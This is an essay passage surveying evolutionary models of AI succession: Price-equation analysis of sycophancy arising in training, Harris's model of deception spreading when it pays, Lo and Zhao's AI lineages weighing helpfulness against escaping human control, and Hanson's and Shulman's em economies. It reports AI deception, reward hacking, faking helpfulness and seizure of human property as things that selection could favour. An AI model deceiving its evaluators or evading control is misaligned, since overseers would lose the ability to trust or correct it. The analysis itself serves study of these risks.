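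Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) showed in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that the equation also applies inside the training of a single model. The "population" is the model's possible answers, and reinforcement learning makes some more likely and others less so. The researchers trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint, such as a remark that another person had suggested answer D, and the model was rewarded only for correct answers.

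When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. It learned to agree with the user because agreement went along with being right, although nobody had rewarded agreement itself. When the hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, the model hardly followed them at all. With four options, a hint that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a guess, so following it brings no advantage. The Price equation accounted for the change to within 3.3 percentage points.

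The Price equation only accounts for change, however, and someone has to supply the fitnesses. Soubki and colleagues say that it attributes changes to their sources but does not forecast a training run. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, likewise argues that it is useful mainly as a general theory of selection and not as a predictor. According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, Price himself told the biologist W. D. Hamilton in 1973 that the equation was less useful than he had thought, because it did not distinguish selection pressure from the properties of the population. In the example above, the equation does not explain why self-directed AIs should leave 1.2 copies and helpful ones only 1.0, and a model of AI evolution has to explain such differences.

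### AIs that design their successors

If the trait in the Price equation is fitness itself and copies are exact, average fitness rises each generation by the variance of fitness divided by average fitness. In the example, it rises from 1.1 to about 1.109. A variance cannot be negative, so average fitness cannot fall under these conditions. The biologist Ronald Fisher published this result in 1930, and it is known as his fundamental theorem.

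Mutation can break the rule. Harris describes what biologists call survival of the flattest, in which a very fit type may lose to a less fit one if most mutations ruin the fitter type's offspring, while the less fit type's mutants do nearly as well as their parents. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this. An AI that redesigns itself could change far more in one generation than a virus does, so Fisher's theorem offers little guidance on how such AIs would evolve.

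Harris therefore replaces random mutation with a tree of designs. Each point on the tree is a program, and its branches lead to the successors it might design, each with a fixed probability. The tree is endless because the number of possible programs is practically unlimited. Even with a limit of one terabyte per program, there are about 10 to the power of 2.4 trillion possibilities. Evolution along the tree runs one way, since a program never designs its own ancestor.

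In this model, a program's fitness is the amount of computing power that humans give its descendants. Humans might base this amount on how well the program does a job or on their own judgement of it, but they do not control what it designs. To find how common a design will be in the next generation, one multiplies each possible parent's current numbers by its fitness and by the probability that it produces the design, then adds up the results.

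Without further assumptions, fitness need not rise. If every program designs a single successor and each successor is worse than the last, fitness can fall to zero. Human selection can't prevent this because there is never more than one design to choose from. Harris points out that a capable AI might design a worse successor because a temporary loss of fitness could be a necessary step towards long-term success.

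A program's own fitness is therefore a poor guide to how its descendants will do. Suppose lineage A grows by a factor of 1.5 in its first generation and 1.1 in every later one, while lineage B grows by 1.0 at first and then by 1.2. B overtakes A in the sixth generation, and A's share then shrinks towards zero. Harris measures a lineage's average growth factor over the very long run with the lineage exponent, which is 1.1 for A and 1.2 for B. If Z(s) is the total number of a program's descendants after *s* generations, the exponent is the value that the *s*-th root of Z(s) approaches as *s* grows.

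The exponent can fall from a program to its descendants but never rise, because a program's lineage includes everything its descendants produce. In one of Harris's examples, every program has two possible children, one fitter than itself and one less fit, and the size of the step halves with each generation. If the first program has a fitness of 1, a line that always takes the better branch approaches a fitness of 2, while a line that starts with the worse branch can never exceed 1, however well it does afterwards. In the long run, the population share of every line that ever took a worse branch shrinks towards zero.

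Harris's main theorem shows that average fitness approaches the highest value any line can reach, and nearly all programs end up close to that value, if two conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed probability of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only ever makes further copies of itself. Locked copies preserve what earlier designs achieved, even if later designs are worse. For any level just below the maximum, a locked line above that level eventually appears and outgrows everything below it. If programs instead have only a fixed chance of producing a child at least as fit as themselves, average fitness can fluctuate forever.

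AI companies do something similar when they store a model's weights and run them again later. But a locked copy in the mathematical model keeps its fitness indefinitely, whereas an old chatbot may become less useful as people's needs change. High average fitness also does not guarantee safety, because one badly misaligned program might cause a catastrophe even if nearly all the others were excellent.

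### Why deception spreads when it pays

Harris then divides fitness into two parts, one that an AI gets through real capability and one that it gets by deceiving the people who allocate resources. Total fitness is the sum of the two parts, which evolve independently. It can reach its maximum only if both parts do, so under the conditions of the theorem the AIs end up as capable and as deceptive as their designs allow.

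Suppose capability can earn up to 10 units of fitness and deception up to 2. A fully capable honest AI then has a fitness of 10, and an equally capable deceiver has 12. If the two start out equally common and copy themselves exactly, the honest share falls to about 2.5% in 20 generations. A smaller reward for deception would slow the process but lead to the same result.

This depends on deception increasing fitness on balance. Suppose a deceptive AI gets 20% more resources than an honest one when it goes undetected, and none when evaluators detect it. If they detect more than one deceiver in six, deceivers do worse on average than honest AIs. This fits Boudry's point about retraining. But as Müller and colleagues warned, incomplete control favours whatever evades it, so the detection rate may fall over time.

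Harris suggests basing AIs' reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of on human judgement. AIs would then gain no advantage by deceiving people, but they might still exploit flaws in the test. The reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues found in o3 shows that this limitation is serious.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AIs that generate variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. If the test measures the wrong thing, trying more variants only brings the AIs to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their scores keep improving. Selection by real results can eventually correct the population, but this may be slow.

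Harris's model leaves out communication and alliances between AIs. Its AIs cannot adapt their designs to what people or other AIs are doing, or combine code from two lineages. The most important omission for succession is the possibility that humans lose control of the computing power. The model can show how breeding by humans goes wrong, but it cannot show how that breeding might end because humans always keep control.

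### Helping humans as insurance

In Lo and Zhao's model, AIs can become independent of humans. A lineage consists of AIs that share weights and infrastructure, and a generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. In each generation, an AI either helps humans, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour, or uses all its resources to copy itself. An AI that helps makes fewer copies of itself than it could have. Lineages differ in *f*, the share of their AIs that help.

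Lo and Zhao argue that helping humans can benefit an AI lineage because its copies share risks. A flaw in the weights, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown could disable all of them at once, and humans would then decide which AIs to restore. If people favour AIs that have helped them, helping puts a lineage at a slight disadvantage in ordinary generations but makes it more likely to be restored after a disaster. Without this benefit, helpful lineages would be expected to lose to self-directed ones. They might make humanity richer, and richer humans might run more AIs, but self-directed lineages would gain just as much from that without helping.

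Lo and Zhao compare lineages by the average logarithm of their growth factors. Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so a lineage that doubles nine times and then loses every copy has no descendants, even though its growth factor averaged 1.8. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single total loss outweighs any number of good generations.

A simplified case makes the trade-off concrete. The numbers are the author's own illustration and do not come from Lo and Zhao. In 90% of generations nothing goes wrong, and a self-directed AI leaves 2 copies while a helpful one leaves 1.5. In the other 10%, a shared failure disables the whole lineage, and humans restore every helpful AI and no self-directed ones. The lineage's long-run growth rate is then

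0.9 log(2 − 0.5f) + 0.1 log(f)

The rate is highest where its slope is zero, which requires 0.45/(2 − 0.5f) = 0.1/f, so f = 0.4. Selection therefore favours lineages in which 40% of the AIs help, even though helping reduces the number of copies in an ordinary generation.

If self-directed AIs can recover half their numbers unaided, the last term becomes 0.1 log(0.5 + 0.5f). The growth rate then falls as soon as *f* rises above zero, so the best *f* is 0. The table shows how many copies would descend from each original AI after nine ordinary generations and one shared failure.

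| Share of AIs that help | Self-directed AIs cannot recover unaided | Half of them recover unaided |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 256 |
| 40% | 79 | 139 |
| 100% | 38 | 38 |

Helpfulness disappears well before the AIs can fully look after themselves. The best share falls to 30% if self-directed AIs can recover a tenth of their numbers, to 17.5% if they can recover a fifth, and to zero if they can recover about 31%.

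### What keeps the insurance worth buying

When humans offer only restoration, Lo and Zhao's general formula for the favoured share is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(a/h)/(2s − 1)

where a result below 0 counts as 0 and a result above 1 counts as 1. In the formula, *p* is the probability of a shared failure and *c* is the fraction of copies that helping costs, so the first term in the illustrative case is 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. The letters *a* and *h* stand for the AIs' own capacity to restore themselves and the humans' capacity to restore them.

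The remaining parameter, *s*, is targeting accuracy. Humans restore a helpful AI with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so at 50% accuracy they don't discriminate between the two. If accuracy in the illustrative case falls from 100% to 90%, the favoured share drops from 40% to about 29%, even without self-restoration. At 80% accuracy it is 10%, and below about 76% it is zero, so humans could be much better than chance at recognising helpful AIs and still give AIs no reason to help.

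People can also reward helpful AIs in ordinary generations, for example with hardware or capital. Let *B* be the reward as a fraction of what a self-directed AI would normally earn. If (2s − 1)B is at least as large as *c*, the reward makes up for what an AI loses by helping, and selection favours lineages in which every AI helps. Lo and Zhao note that this resembles the kin-selection condition *rb > c*, with targeting accuracy in place of relatedness. Accurate favouritism could therefore have the same effect as kinship. In the illustrative case, the reward would have to be at least 25% with perfect targeting and about 42% with 80% accuracy.

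AIs may come to need human help less. A lineage could invest in its own backups and repairs, and Lo and Zhao find that once this protects it more than spending the same resources on helping would, the favoured share of helpful AIs drops abruptly to zero. Growth in the number of AIs can have the same effect more gradually. If humans can carry out only a fixed amount of repair, each AI can expect less of it as the population grows, and eventually the expected repair no longer makes up for the resources spent on helping.

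Humans may also stop targeting their help at the AIs that deserve it. Checking which AIs deserve help takes effort, but everyone can benefit from the better behaviour that results. If everyone benefits equally, people who leave the checking to others do better than those who check, and in the model they have more descendants. Eventually nobody checks, and AIs no longer gain by helping. If the people who check keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can spread, but usually only once enough people do it.

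This is hard to take literally, since the model treats checking AIs as a heritable habit that spreads over human generations, each as long as 25 to 120 AI generations. But companies can free-ride without any genetic inheritance, because a company that pays for careful evaluation bears the whole cost while its competitors may share the benefits. Societies often deal with such problems through taxes and regulators, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they leave out these institutions.

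### When some help is too little

Selection favours the share of helpful AIs that is best for the AIs' own growth, which may be less than humans need. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful activity makes the human population grow, that self-directed activity makes it shrink, and that both effects strengthen as the ratio of AIs to humans rises. Consider the case where a helpful AI does as much good as a self-directed one does harm, and AIs are so numerous that their effects outweigh everything else. The human population then shrinks unless at least half of the AIs are helpful, so the 40% in the illustrative case would not be enough.

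Whether humans would then die out depends on how self-sufficient the AIs are. If AIs cannot restore themselves at all, a shrinking human population can repair fewer of them, so shared failures reduce their numbers and the harm they do. Lo and Zhao prove that in this case the human population cannot dwindle to nothing. If AIs can keep growing without human help, the decline may reinforce itself, because a smaller population can offer less repair, which gives AIs less reason to help humans.

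Luck can decide the outcome. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, five shared failures during the first human generation slowed the growth of AI, and the human population later flourished. In another with the same starting point but only one early failure, humans declined towards extinction. In 52% of 1,000 runs, the share of helpful AIs rose within ten human generations to the level that humans needed.

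Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters, assuming that AIs could not restore themselves. Selection favoured enough helpfulness for human survival in only 2.4% of them. With a reward of 20% in ordinary generations, the figure was 36.4%, and with more favourable ranges for four of the parameters it was 99.7%. The results therefore depend heavily on the assumptions, and Lo and Zhao warn that these percentages are not probabilities of real outcomes, because nobody knows how often failures of this kind will occur or how accurately people will target their help.

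The model's results depend heavily on some of its assumptions. Lo and Zhao normally let each copy in a lineage choose independently, so that 40% can help while 60% do not. But copies of one model might all behave alike, and a lineage would then do best by helping either completely or not at all. In the illustrative case, complete helpfulness would win if self-directed AIs could recover less than about 7.5% of their numbers unaided, and complete self-direction would win if they could recover more.

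The AIs in the model also cannot plan. Most of the results concern a population that has already reached the share that selection favours. In three simulated cases, reaching that share typically took between 12 and 45 human generations, so AIs could remain helpful for centuries after selection had stopped favouring helpfulness.

### Where human choice still counts

In both models, human choices affect which AIs spread, so neither supports the claim that selection will determine humanity's successors regardless of those choices. In Harris's model, humans set fitness directly. In Lo and Zhao's, the AIs that selection favours depend on which ones humans restore, how accurately they choose and what rewards they offer.

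But selection depends on what people actually reward and punish, not on what they intend. Lo and Zhao show how harsh punishment can backfire. Suppose humans restrict the copying of AIs they judge to be self-directed, but misjudge 10% of them. Helping reduces an AI's copies by 10%, faking helpfulness by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%. If the penalty removes less than about 12% of an AI's copies, self-directed AIs win. A penalty above about 56% favours fakers, because helpful AIs are sometimes penalised by mistake and fakers never are. Genuinely helpful AIs win only when the penalty is between these two levels.

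The effects of good choices may also not last. If humans stopped favouring helpful AIs and helping still reduced an AI's copies by 5%, the ratio of fully helpful to fully self-directed AIs would fall by about 92% over 50 AI generations. In Lo and Zhao's model, once self-directed AIs can recover enough of their numbers unaided (about 31% in the illustrative case), even perfectly targeted restoration cannot make helping worthwhile as insurance. Only rewards in ordinary times could then make it worthwhile, and humans would need to offer something that AIs could not simply take.

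Neither model includes rivalry between AI developers. Harris gives humanity a single rule for allocating computing power, and Lo and Zhao mostly give it a single policy for restoring AIs. Hendrycks's argument begins with companies and militaries that cannot agree on any such rule, so neither model tests his first premise. If a company that rewards honest AIs loses its customers to one that rewards persuasive AIs, competition between the companies will determine which AIs receive computing power.

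## The em economy and wages at subsistence

Robin Hanson starts from the competition that both models leave out. An em is a working software copy of a particular human brain. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson asks what would happen to wages, and then to values, if companies could copy ems cheaply and nobody controlled how many there were. He first made the argument in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). In a talk also called *The Age of Em*, he presented the result as his best guess at what would follow if people did the least to avoid it, and told the audience they didn't have to like it.

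Making an em would take cheap parallel computers, a scan showing how the cells of one brain connect, and a model of how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Nobody would need to understand how the brain thinks, just as a programmer can run an old program on a new computer by making the new machine imitate the old one. Owners could therefore copy an em, erase it, or run it faster or slower, but could do little to edit its mind.

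Hanson expected ems to come first because he thought ordinary AI might take another two to four centuries. AI has advanced far faster than he expected, so there may never be an em era. But the wage argument applies to any workers that are cheap to copy, whether or not they are made from brain scans.

### How wages fall to the cost of hardware

Suppose a million people each earn $60,000 a year drafting contracts, and an em of one of the best costs $10,000 a year to run, including hardware, energy and cooling. Whoever pays for a copy can gain up to $50,000 a year. The copy needs no childhood or training, so it can start work at once. If the em has no savings, lenders can pay for the copy and take repayment out of its wages.

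Each additional worker makes the next contract a little less valuable. Suppose the wage halves whenever the number of workers quadruples. These figures are illustrative, not Hanson's.

| Workers | Yearly wage | Yearly gain from one more copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $60,000 | $50,000 |
| 4 million | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| 16 million | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| 36 million | $10,000 | $0 |

Copying stops at 36 million workers, when a copy earns exactly what it costs to run, a subsistence wage of $10,000 a year. Total wages have risen from $60 billion a year to $360 billion, so the economy has grown although each worker earns less. Human contract lawyers can't pay for food and housing on $10,000, so they have had to stop working.

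Wages could still fall even if most ems refused to make low-wage copies of themselves. If every capable em declined to make copies that would earn less than $25,000, copying would stop at about 5.8 million workers. Hanson calls this a values limit rather than a subsistence limit. But if a single good lawyer would accept $15,000, lenders could keep copying her until the wage fell that far, and the others would lose their jobs. This argument assumes that the ems have not organised to avoid competing with one another.

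Hanson's reasoning follows Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Malthus's argument describes farming societies fairly well. The economic historian Brad DeLong (2026), in his course notes *WEEK 2*, says that between 5000 BC and 1500 better technology led to more people, not better lives. Since then, output has grown faster than population. Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan, in *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on the blog Bet On It, calls the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans in recent centuries but thinks it would apply once people could copy minds like software. Suppose an invention doubled the value of every em lawyer's work. The wage would jump to $20,000, but copying would resume until there were 144 million workers earning $10,000 each.

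Hanson also estimates that an em economy would double every month. Caplan considers this Hanson's craziest claim, because zoning laws, scarce natural resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would slow growth. Caplan may well be right, but the wage argument would still hold, because it requires only that the number of ems grow faster than the demand for their work.

### Limits on copying

Suppose a world authority issues permits for only 4 million workers of this kind. The wage stays at $30,000, and each em brings in $20,000 more than it costs. Who gets that money depends on who owns the permits. Ems that own their permits will live well. If employers own the permits, they can pay $10,000 and keep the rest, because they can replace any em that objects with a copy of one that doesn't.

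If every em owes a tax of $5,000 a year, copying stops when there are 16 million workers earning $15,000 each, of which they keep $10,000. The tax reduces the number of ems without making them richer, and it raises $80 billion a year. Hanson preferred taxes to bans in 1994 and suggested giving the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose out. He conceded that, counted per copy, this would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich.

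Either measure would have to apply almost everywhere. If one country allowed unlimited copying, its ems could draft contracts for the rest of the world. Hanson agrees that strict population control would let a small number of ems be rich, but says someone would have to check what every computer in the world was running. He calls this possible but dangerous.

An em could also decline to copy itself while others multiplied. In *Good News About Subsistence*, also on Bet On It, Caplan argues that people who have few children and invest the money they save will be increasingly outnumbered but need not die out. The same would be true of an em with enough capital to cover its running costs, but not of one that lived on its wages, because the copies of other ems would push those wages down.

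### Whom employers would copy

Employers would have little reason to copy a mediocre em when a brilliant one costs no more to copy. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of the few hundred humans who are most productive in the em economy, and compares these humans to Nobel laureates and Olympic gold medallists. Extra pay for being clever or healthy would mostly disappear, since clever and healthy ems would be as plentiful as any others. Hanson predicts from research on productive workers that typical ems would be conscientious, married, religious, mentally around 40 or 50 years old, and workaholic.

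Temperament would matter as well as ability. Low wages would favour people who find life worth living even when it is hard, and lenders would seek them out because they are the most likely to repay. Ems that copied themselves just because they liked having copies around would become numerous for a while but then fall behind in wealth. Hanson expects the most successful lineages to be those that get the best long-term return on their spending, including spending on leisure that makes them more productive.

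Attitudes to death would change too. Suppose an em makes a copy that will do an afternoon's work and then end. The copy might believe it is about to die, or it might see its end as no worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much, since another version of it will carry on. Hanson predicts that the second attitude will spread because ems that hold it can do jobs that others would refuse, though he doesn't claim it is philosophically correct.

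In one of his examples, a plumber remembers a life of leisure in which he worked only two hours a day for twenty years. In fact, a thousand copies of him each did a two-hour job every day, and only one of them went on to the next day, so about 99% of the running time went on work.

Selection among ems is breeding, because employers and lenders decide which ems to copy, but it could still lead to an evolutionary future. An employer who preferred ems with more hobbies and a stronger attachment to life would pay more for the same work and lose business to rivals.

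### Groups of copies that accept deletion

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010), Carl Shulman argued that competition would favour groups of related ems whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He called these groups superorganisms, a term biologists use for colonies of social insects.

Much of a superorganism's advantage would come from deleting its members freely. People work much better when rested and interested than when tired or bored. A superorganism could save an em in its most productive state, run a copy on a short task, delete the copy and start the next task with a fresh one. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. A superorganism could also teach a million copies by different methods, keep the ones that learned best and delete the rest. Ems concerned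 for their own survival would try to escape such treatment.

At subsistence wages, even a modest advantage would be decisive. Suppose a self-concerned em costs $10,000 a year to run and earns exactly that, while a superorganism gets 20% more work out of the same hardware. Each of its members earns $12,000 at first, so the superorganism keeps adding copies until competition lowers a self-concerned em's earnings to about $8,300 a year, and self-concerned ems can no longer afford to run.

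Some people already hold views that would make deletion acceptable. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers whether a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards survival. Shulman notes that deletion isn't quite the same, because a deleted em leaves behind copies that share its past but do not continue from its last moment. Other ems might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death for a country.

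Shulman doubted that national laws could prevent this, since a country that allowed superorganisms might outgrow the others within weeks. He thought only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, could control the process. But superorganisms might also make a singleton easier to create. Rival governments could send joint inspection teams of copies whose loyalty they had tested, then reset the copies to a saved state so that they took no secrets home. Shulman therefore suggested choosing and testing the first ems carefully, in the hope that superorganisms descended from them would keep something closer to human values.

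Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the same gains. An em could agree before copying that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to live. Copies that do different jobs also learn different things, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A superorganism that kept everyone's values the same by repeatedly resetting its members to a single version would lose much of this knowledge.

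Hanson's objection is stronger against very large superorganisms than against the spread of ems that accept deletion. As he partly admits, his contracts would also favour ems that accept deletion, because an em that refuses to end when its money runs out is a bad risk for lenders. He thinks this would require much weaker selection than devotion to a superorganism would.

### How poor is poor?

Ems could be poor without having bad lives, but even if their lives were good, their world could be worse than ours. Whether they would be poor depends partly on how we measure poverty. In Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, Peter McCluskey points out that ems could just as well be described as rich people with high living expenses. A virtual penthouse costs almost nothing to provide, and the main thing an em at subsistence can't afford is time away from work.

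McCluskey also asks whether wages would settle 1% or 50% above subsistence. He thought Hanson was hinting at 50%. In a comment under the review, a commenter who is apparently Hanson guesses that 10% would be typical, with variation between individuals. In the illustrative case, 1% is $100 a year, 10% is $1,000 and 50% is $5,000. If the running cost already covers the time an em needs to rest so that it can work, and the em spends the surplus on time for itself, each year of work buys less than four days off at 1%, about five weeks at 10% and six months at 50%.

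Competition would push wages towards the lowest of these figures, but a family of copies that could do a job better than any other em could keep its wage up by agreeing to limit its numbers. Ems could also retire cheaply by slowing down, because running costs are roughly proportional to speed. At 1% of normal speed an em would need only $100 a year, although a century in the outside world would feel to it like one year.

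### Whether em lives would be bad

Hanson points out that almost all animals, and almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, lived at subsistence. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan imagines telling middle-class parents that their child will earn a subsistence wage, but that nearly every animal in history has had the same fate. He thinks this would make the parents feel worse. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that he had only called the fact "worth remembering", which is different from telling people not to worry.

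Subsistence has been common in history, but that is not evidence that it is pleasant. DeLong describes life for most people in the farming age as nasty, brutish and short. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) reports that, in surveys, people living in poverty do not share some outsiders' romantic view of it.

Hanson's better argument is that em poverty would be unlike human poverty. Ems need not suffer hunger, sickness, exhaustion or dirt. They would also avoid much of the pain of low status, since nearly everyone around them would be poor too. Caplan thinks this overstates the quality of em life, because employers could still deliberately inflict hunger and pain to make ems work harder.

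Hanson replied that threats of pain are useful mainly for routine physical labour, while most em jobs would require care, initiative or creativity. Caplan answered in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin* that Hanson's evidence comes from workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they built a bomb quickly for fear of execution. Slave owners often didn't know how much a slave could do, so harsh targets led to many pointless punishments, but em owners could find out by testing other copies.

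In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson reviewed the economic history and found that slaves had usually been a minority even where slavery was common, and that owners often gave slaves in complex jobs more freedom and a share of the income. He also expected the first ems to be volunteers, because scanning would probably destroy the original brain and few people would agree to it if they expected to become slaves. But he accepted that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved em could fill a whole sector.

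Subsistence wages would leave slave owners little to take. If free ems earn 1% more than their running cost of $10,000 a year, an owner who pays only the running cost saves $100 a year, and guarding the em may cost more than that. Slavery would then be profitable only if enslaved ems produced more than free ones. The Soviet bomb is a single case, so it is weak evidence that fear generally produces better work. But the historical record offers limited reassurance, because no slave owner could make a million copies of the one person who worked best under threat.

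Caplan does not consider his forecast a tragedy because he doubts that ems would be conscious. If they were not, he wrote in a later post, they would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder. Someone who thinks that ems would be conscious but agrees with the rest of his argument should find the em economy horrifying.

### Whether the em world would be worse than ours

In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander grants that ems might be happy to work eighteen hours a day because the economy would have selected people who feel that way. He still regards such a world as a loss. The people in *Brave New World* also have safety, plenty of food and full employment, but readers see the novel as a dystopia because they value other things too.

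Hanson asks readers to look at the em era from the point of view of its typical residents before rejecting it. This is a fair request, and if those residents were content, that would be good evidence that their lives were worth living. It would be weaker evidence that the change had been an improvement, because competition would have selected for people content with the em era, leaving few or no copies of those who would have hated it.

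Alexander also fears that employers would alter em minds with the equivalent of strong stimulants, or take control of the brain's reward centres, until ems could think of nothing but their current task. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that this would be bad for business, because breaks make people more productive, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and friendships help people work together. He also pointed out that many of the people we most admire are workaholics. He offers no assurance about the long term, when competition might remove leisure and even consciousness.

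The verdict also depends on whether one values total or average happiness. Trillions of ems with modestly good lives might have more happiness in total than billions of richer humans, but less per person. Someone who cares mainly about what humans keep or lose would look instead at the people who never became ems.

Humans would all have to stop working. As a group they would own most of the capital at first, so a fast-growing economy would make them very rich, but anyone with no savings or insurance could starve. Caplan calls the humans in Hanson's scenario "ultimately in charge", like a company's shareholders. If so, the arrival of ems would not yet be succession. But human control might not last, since ems running a thousand times faster than humans would live through a thousand years in one of ours. Caplan calculates that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property,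 the chance over one human year would be about 40%, which implies around a hundred generations in that year. Hanson claimed only "a reasonable hope" that ems would leave human property alone, because they would rely on the same legal and financial institutions.

### What applies to other AIs

The wage argument applies to any AI that can do a job as well as a person and that competing firms can copy. Hanson makes the same point about robots in general. Once factories can make a substitute for a worker cheaply, wages fall to the cost of making it, which may be far below what a human needs to live. Limits on copying would also work in much the same way. A company that keeps its best model's weights secret can charge more than the model costs to run, but only until a rival offers an equally good one.

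In *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, a 2010 seminar at Oxford, Shulman also extended his argument to intelligent programs in general. Selection might not have to change such programs as much as ems, since a program that isn't a copy of a person may never have feared deletion.

An em at subsistence is poor, because it receives $10,000 and spends it on the computing that keeps it running. However, an AI that owns nothing and has no interests of its own cannot be poor, and the same $10,000 is just its owner's computing bill.

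Hanson's predictions about marriage, religion and working habits rely much more on ems being human-like. Caplan tested claims from five random pages of the book and judged 80% of them wrong, mainly because he expects employers to copy the most docile and "robot-like" people. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted 12 disagreements among 19 usable claims and traced 6 of them to this assumption about ems' personalities. That part of the book offers little guidance about AIs that are not copies of people.

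Two of Hanson's reassurances also depend on ems' human origins. He expects breaks and daydreams to survive because they help human brains work well, but an AI with a different design might do better without them. He also expects the first ems to avoid slavery because they would be volunteers, who could refuse to be scanned. An AI built from scratch cannot refuse to be created, and its makers decide from the beginning whether it can own anything or stop working.

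## How competition could remove consciousness and leisure

Hanson's ems earn little, but they still have human minds, because their owners can copy a brain but don't know how to edit it. Competition could change minds much more once companies learned to take them apart. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways this could destroy most of what people value while the economy kept growing: minds could stop being conscious, or they could stay conscious but do nothing except work.

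Bostrom raises these two possibilities to weaken what he calls the Panglossian view, after the optimistic tutor in Voltaire's *Candide*, and does not predict either one. On this view, evolution has led from single cells to thinking creatures, and human societies have since become richer and healthier, so we can trust the process to continue in a good direction.

We would see a record of progress even if progress were very rare. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life begins, it dies out before any creature can think about its own history. Every creature that does think about its history will then live on one of the remaining planets and look back on billions of years of progress. We therefore can't use the record to judge whether progress was likely.

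Another problem is that a good trend can end. In Forethought's *Consciousness and Competition*, a 2025 podcast interview, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a process that turns small fish into bigger fish, which then eat the smaller ones. A middle-sized fish exists because of this process but has good reason to want it to stop.

These points remove a reason for optimism, but they don't show that things will get worse. The case for worry depends on whether the two scenarios are plausible.

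### Minds that outsource themselves

In the first scenario, neuroscientists learn to isolate what Bostrom calls modules, the parts of an em's mind that do particular jobs, and connect them to modules from other minds. An em can then rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts. Later it rents a language module, and eventually an executive module that makes its personal decisions. Some ems prefer to do these things themselves, but they are less efficient, so the others outcompete them. Eventually, modules that trade services may replace whole minds entirely.

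This economy could be richer and more intricate than ours, but there might be nobody in it to benefit. Bostrom compares its larger structures to corporations and states. A corporation is complex and pursues goals, but we generally assume that it has no feelings beyond those of the people in it and that closing it down doesn't harm the corporation itself. Bostrom doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans as such, since a conscious machine would matter as much as a conscious person. The catastrophe would be a world containing only machines that aren't conscious.

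Bostrom admits that outsourcing might not be efficient. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module designed to fit it, so the best unit could be about as complex as a human mind. Companies similarly keep some work in-house because finding and managing outside suppliers costs money. But human minds evolved in brains that nobody could copy or rewire at will. Once those limits disappeared, it would be a coincidence if the human design were still the best.

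That is a good reason to expect minds organised differently from ours, but they wouldn't necessarily be unconscious. According to global workspace theory, a leading scientific theory of consciousness, a mind is conscious when it makes information available to many specialised processes at once. A network of modules that constantly shared information might meet that condition better than a human brain does.

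### Whether selection would keep consciousness

Bostrom's first scenario requires consciousness to be a competitive disadvantage that a mind can avoid. Carlsmith gives a reason to think consciousness is useful, at least in humans. People talk about being conscious, and if their words are evidence that they are, consciousness must affect what they say. It may be closely connected to keeping track of one's own mental states and one's place in the world. Any capable agent is likely to need that ability, so if consciousness always comes with it, competition will favour conscious minds.

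However, something can be useful without being the only way to do a job. Feathers help birds to fly, but bats and aeroplanes fly without them. Human consciousness might be one solution among many, or a by-product with no function. Carlsmith also imagines people who build a birdlike machine without understanding flight. The machine might flap its wings, but it probably wouldn't fly. An AI could similarly have many of the features we associate with consciousness but lack the one needed for it.

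The main danger to consciousness probably comes from competition rewarding changes to a mind's algorithm after it moves to a computer, rather than from the move itself. Carlsmith imagines that a person's brain turned out to be a computer made of gold, and that someone rebuilt it in silver to run the same algorithm. The silver brain would behave identically and would report being conscious as a result of the same computation, so he thinks it would be conscious too. He is less sure that anyone could replace a real brain piece by piece, because its cells may depend on their exact chemistry. But if an em preserves whatever the brain computes, it need not lose consciousness by running on a computer.

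It would be hard to tell whether such changes had removed consciousness. Today's AI systems learn from human writing, so they can talk about inner experience whether or not they have any. Carlsmith suggests that better evidence would come from AIs that had never encountered the idea of consciousness but invented a word for something that raised all the same puzzles. If AIs with very different designs kept doing this, it would suggest that consciousness tends to accompany intelligence, which would make Bostrom's first scenario much less likely.

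There may also be no definite moment at which consciousness disappears. On a view that Carlsmith calls deflationary physicalism, asking whether a machine is conscious is like asking whether a self-replicating computer pattern is alive. Once we know everything the pattern does, we only have to decide how to use the word "alive". If that is right, outsourcing could take away a mind's memory, feelings and self-awareness one at a time, and we would have to decide which losses mattered. Carlsmith finds this view the most scientifically comfortable but cannot bring himself to believe it.

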